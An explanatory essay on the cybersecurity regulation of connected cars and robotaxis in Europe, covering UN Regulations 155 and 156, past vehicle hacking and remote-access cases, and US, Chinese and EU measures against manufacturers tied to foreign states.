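Journal du Net's *Avec Diversify EU, la Commission européenne veut protéger les voitures connectées* (2026) cites an estimate of 50 million connected cars in Europe. An attack on even a small share of them could cause serious disruption. If a city had 500,000 cars, with a tenth of them on the road at rush hour and 2% of those from one brand, a malicious update that stopped that brand's cars would leave 1,000 stranded in traffic. Drivers could steer to the roadside as their cars slowed, but a robotaxi has no driver to do that.

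In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile network to take control of a Jeep Cherokee and cut its power while a journalist was driving it on an American motorway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners a USB stick with new software. The mobile operator also blocked the attack route in its network, which protected the cars of owners who never used the stick.

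In June 2024 another group of researchers told Kia that flaws in its web systems let them locate, unlock and start most of its cars built since about 2013, using only the number plate. Kia fixed the flaws on its servers by mid-August, so owners didn't have to do anything, but millions of cars stayed exposed for two months after the report. Kia found no sign that criminals had used the flaws.

In 2025, Oslo's public transport authority, Ruter, tested a Chinese Yutong bus inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach it. Ruter found that the manufacturer itself had remote access to the bus for updates and diagnostics, including access to the battery and power controls, and could in theory have stopped it. Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had misused this access. Norway had roughly 850 Yutong buses at the time. Ruter responded by tightening its purchasing requirements and planning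 to delay incoming signals so that staff could inspect updates before they reached a bus.

### The audit and the threat list

UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29, requires two approvals in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). An authority first audits the carmaker's cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes the company uses to find and treat risks from a vehicle type's development until the last car of that type leaves the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority then examines each vehicle type. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

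For each type, the maker must assess every risk on a list in the regulation's annex. The list covers seven areas:

- the maker's servers
- the car's communication links
- the update process
- people who help an attacker by mistake
- external connections, such as plugged-in devices
- data and code in the car
- weaknesses in the design

The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the maker left out a listed threat, did too little testing or gave too little information.

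The maker writes the risk assessment, so a lenient authority could accept a weak one. To guard against this, the regulation, unlike most vehicle rules, requires an authority to send its assessment methods to its counterparts in other countries before granting its first approval. They have 14 days to comment. If the authorities still disagree, the UN working party must settle a common interpretation.

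Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, as Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A robotaxi software supplier therefore can't get its own certificate, and the carmaker has to pass the requirements on to it by contract.

The maker must keep monitoring cars after registration, partly through the cars' own logs, and report to the authority at least once a year. It must deal with serious weaknesses "within a reasonable timeframe". The regulation doesn't specify a number of days, so an authority would have to decide whether Kia's two months were reasonable.

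Enforcement gets harder once production ends. The monitoring duty continues, but the main penalty is losing the certificate and possibly the approval, which manufacturers need mostly to sell new cars. This affects many cars, since they usually stay in use for years after production ends. GRVA has been asked for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production.

### An update to the steering, step by step

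UN Regulation 156 requires an audited management system for vehicle software updates. The software company itemis points out that the regulation applies to updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent over the air. Each approved vehicle system can carry an identification number tied to its software version. The testing company UL Solutions gives the example of steering software, whose number begins with "RX79" because UN Regulation 79 covers steering.

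Suppose a lane-keeping system is approved to steer up to a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², the limit its maker declared when applying. In a bend with a radius of 300 m, it can hold the lane at up to 88 km/h, because √(2 × 300) = 24.5 m/s. The maker wants to raise the limit to 2.5 m/s², which would allow 99 km/h.

1. The maker checks whether the update affects the approval. It does, because the declared limit changes.
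2. The maker tests the new version and asks the approval authority for an extension. Regulation 79 allows passenger cars up to 3 m/s², so the authority can grant one.
3. The software gets a new identification number.
4. The maker works out which cars have suitable hardware and tells their owners what will change.
5. Each car checks that the update is genuine and installs it only when this is safe. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state.

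After step 1, a new menu colour would need only an entry in the maker's records. A limit of 3.5 m/s² would fail at step 2. Hands-free motorway driving would need approval under a different regulation, number 171.

The extension does not automatically settle what may happen to cars already on the road, because national registration law also applies to them. In slides for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) listed harmonising those laws as an open point. In April 2026 a UN task force was also still discussing which regulations should use the identification numbers.

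The maker makes the first judgement, at step 1, which is the weakest part of the procedure. The steering example is easy to judge because a declared number changes, but retraining a neural network may not change any declared number. An authority auditing the update system should therefore ask for the same tests before and after retraining, not just a statement that the approval is unaffected.

Regulation 156 also protects the software update channel, which a company can use to recall a robotaxi fleet within days and an attacker could use to damage it just as fast.

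### Why some models disappeared

Several carmakers stopped selling older models in the EU rather than adapt them to the cybersecurity rules. Volkswagen dropped the small up! and the Transporter 6.1 van, and Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan in 2024 while still building it for other markets. Thomas Schäfer, then head of the Volkswagen brand, said the up! would have needed a completely new electronic architecture, which was too expensive. Porsche later said the missing models were partly responsible for a fall in its European sales.

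These cases show that adding security to an old design is expensive, but they are weak evidence of what it costs in a new one. If the work costs €100 million, for example, it adds €2,000 per car to a model with only 50,000 sales left, but €100 per car to a new model that sells a million. The up! dated from 2011 and small cars earn little, so the rules probably just ended it sooner, though buyers still lost a cheap car.

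Robotaxi companies could run into the same problem, since many build on existing car models. Before ordering thousands of vehicles, an operator should check how long the base model will stay in production.

### When the manufacturer is the risk

Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to manage risks from its suppliers, but not to assess whether a government could order the carmaker itself to send a harmful update. An ordinary security test would not treat Yutong's access to the Norwegian buses as a flaw, because the manufacturer needs that access for maintenance.

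The concern about China rests largely on its 2017 intelligence law, which requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Governments are deciding how much to pay to remove the capability to use connected cars for sabotage, although there is no public evidence that China has done this in Europe.

| | Measure | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Bans connectivity hardware and software, and automated driving software, with ties to China or Russia | Software from model year 2027, already on sale; hardware from model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |
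| China | Standards GB 44495 (security), GB 44496 (updates) and GB 44497 (data recorders for automated driving) | New types since 1 January 2026; types approved earlier from 1 January 2028 |
| EU | Powers over high-risk suppliers; limits on remote access through type-approval | Not yet law in early December 2026 |

The US Commerce Department adopted its rule in January 2025. From model year 2027, the rule also bars carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from selling connected cars in the US, even if they build them there. It covers only passenger vehicles of up to about 4.5 tonnes, so it would not affect a city bus like those in Norway, and it does not cover sensors such as lidar. Software finished before 17 March 2026 is exempt as long as no Chinese or Russian firm maintains it afterwards. This condition makes sense because the risk depends more on who can change the code in future than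 on who wrote it.

Congress may go much further. *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026) describes a draft bill that would ban the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, in phases from January 2027. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) reports that proposed ownership thresholds could affect carmakers based elsewhere. The Swedish carmaker Volvo Cars, for example, might be affected because the Chinese group Geely controls it.

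China's three standards apply to both domestic and foreign brands. The first two resemble the UN regulations but specify more of the tests. The security standard bars cars from sending data directly abroad, except data that users send themselves, for example through a browser. The recorder standard requires data from around a crash or near-crash, as well as a log of who was driving. A European carmaker therefore needs separate data systems for China. China has also kept Teslas away from military sites since 2021, so similar European limits would have a precedent there.

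### What the EU and its members have proposed

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let it designate countries as sources of digital risk, and let authorities exclude suppliers with ties to them from essential infrastructure. EU governments dropped the country designations in early December because they feared Chinese retaliation, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). They kept the power to act against individual companies. The Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis objected that not naming adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

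About a week later, the Commission was due to present a trade package with security rules for connected cars, Euronews' *What's in the EU's new China trade package* (2026) reported on the eve of the package's publication. The Commission planned to change the type-approval rules to prevent remote access to cars and their parts from countries where nobody can verify or halt that access, according to China Money Network's *EU Targets China Dependencies With New Trade and Economic Security Package* (2026). It would name those countries later, using the approach in its Cybersecurity Act proposal. Governments had just rejected that approach, so this part will probably meet the same resistance. Another tool in the package, DiversifyEU, would allow tariffs, quotas or export restrictions where the EU depends dangerously on high-risk suppliers.

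The Commission also considered an automatic "flight mode" that would stop cars from collecting data about their surroundings in areas that member states designate as sensitive. Poland and Czechia have already taken steps to keep such cars away from military sites. Banning the cars from these sites does not stop soldiers from using them elsewhere. In September 2026, Norwegian reservists on an exercise in Oslo used rented cars from the Chinese brand Deepal, according to Journal du Net.

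Flight mode would work for a car with a human driver, but an automated car can't drive without observing its surroundings. If it also lost its link to the technical supervisor, German law would require it to stop, possibly outside the barracks. The rule should allow such a car to process images for driving but not to store or send them. Flight mode also depends on the maker's own software, so it protects much better against careless data collection than against a hostile maker.

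In November, more than a dozen MEPs asked the Commission to assess whether cars from the Chinese carmaker BYD are a security threat and whether public bodies should stop buying them, according to AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026). The US military had banned BYD vehicles from its Kadena air base in Japan the month before, without giving specific reasons.

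### Restricting access or restricting origin

A country ban is simple to apply, and it fits the argument that Chinese law applies to every Chinese company, whatever its safeguards. A company ban requires evidence against each firm, and a ban on BYD would miss a Chinese communication module inside a German car.

A country ban could do serious harm to European companies. When China cut its rare earth exports in 2025 during its trade conflict with the United States, European carmakers were affected because they need these materials. Beijing could also restrict European firms that sell cars in China. In Zagreb, a ban on Chinese driving software would stop Verne's robotaxis until the company found another supplier, repeated much of its safety case and obtained a new approval. The main alternatives include American systems, so the city might only replace one foreign dependence with another. As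 with Botsch and Huber's option of protecting critical technologies, the outcome depends largely on whether European firms could supply the replacement.

The EU could avoid part of this cost with a rule on access, requiring a company within its jurisdiction to check and release every update to steering, braking or power controls before it reaches a car. Reviewers may still miss a harmful change among millions of lines of code, and the checks would delay urgent security repairs unless reviewers worked around the clock. But the rule would stop a foreign government from disabling a fleet with a single order to the maker, and the EU could apply it to American and European cars too, without naming China.

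Restrictions based on origin are easier to justify for military vehicles and public purchases, where the state is the buyer and the number of cars is small. For private cars and robotaxis, the case for origin restrictions depends on whether access controls can work, which the EU could test on a few fleets first.

Fleet operators can use contracts to protect their vehicles before any new law is passed. A contract can state who may send updates and from which country, and give the operator time to test each update on a few vehicles. It can also give the operator a way to cut the maker's connection. In a driverless fleet, that connection must be separate from the supervisor's link, because otherwise cutting it would stop all the fleet's cars on the road.
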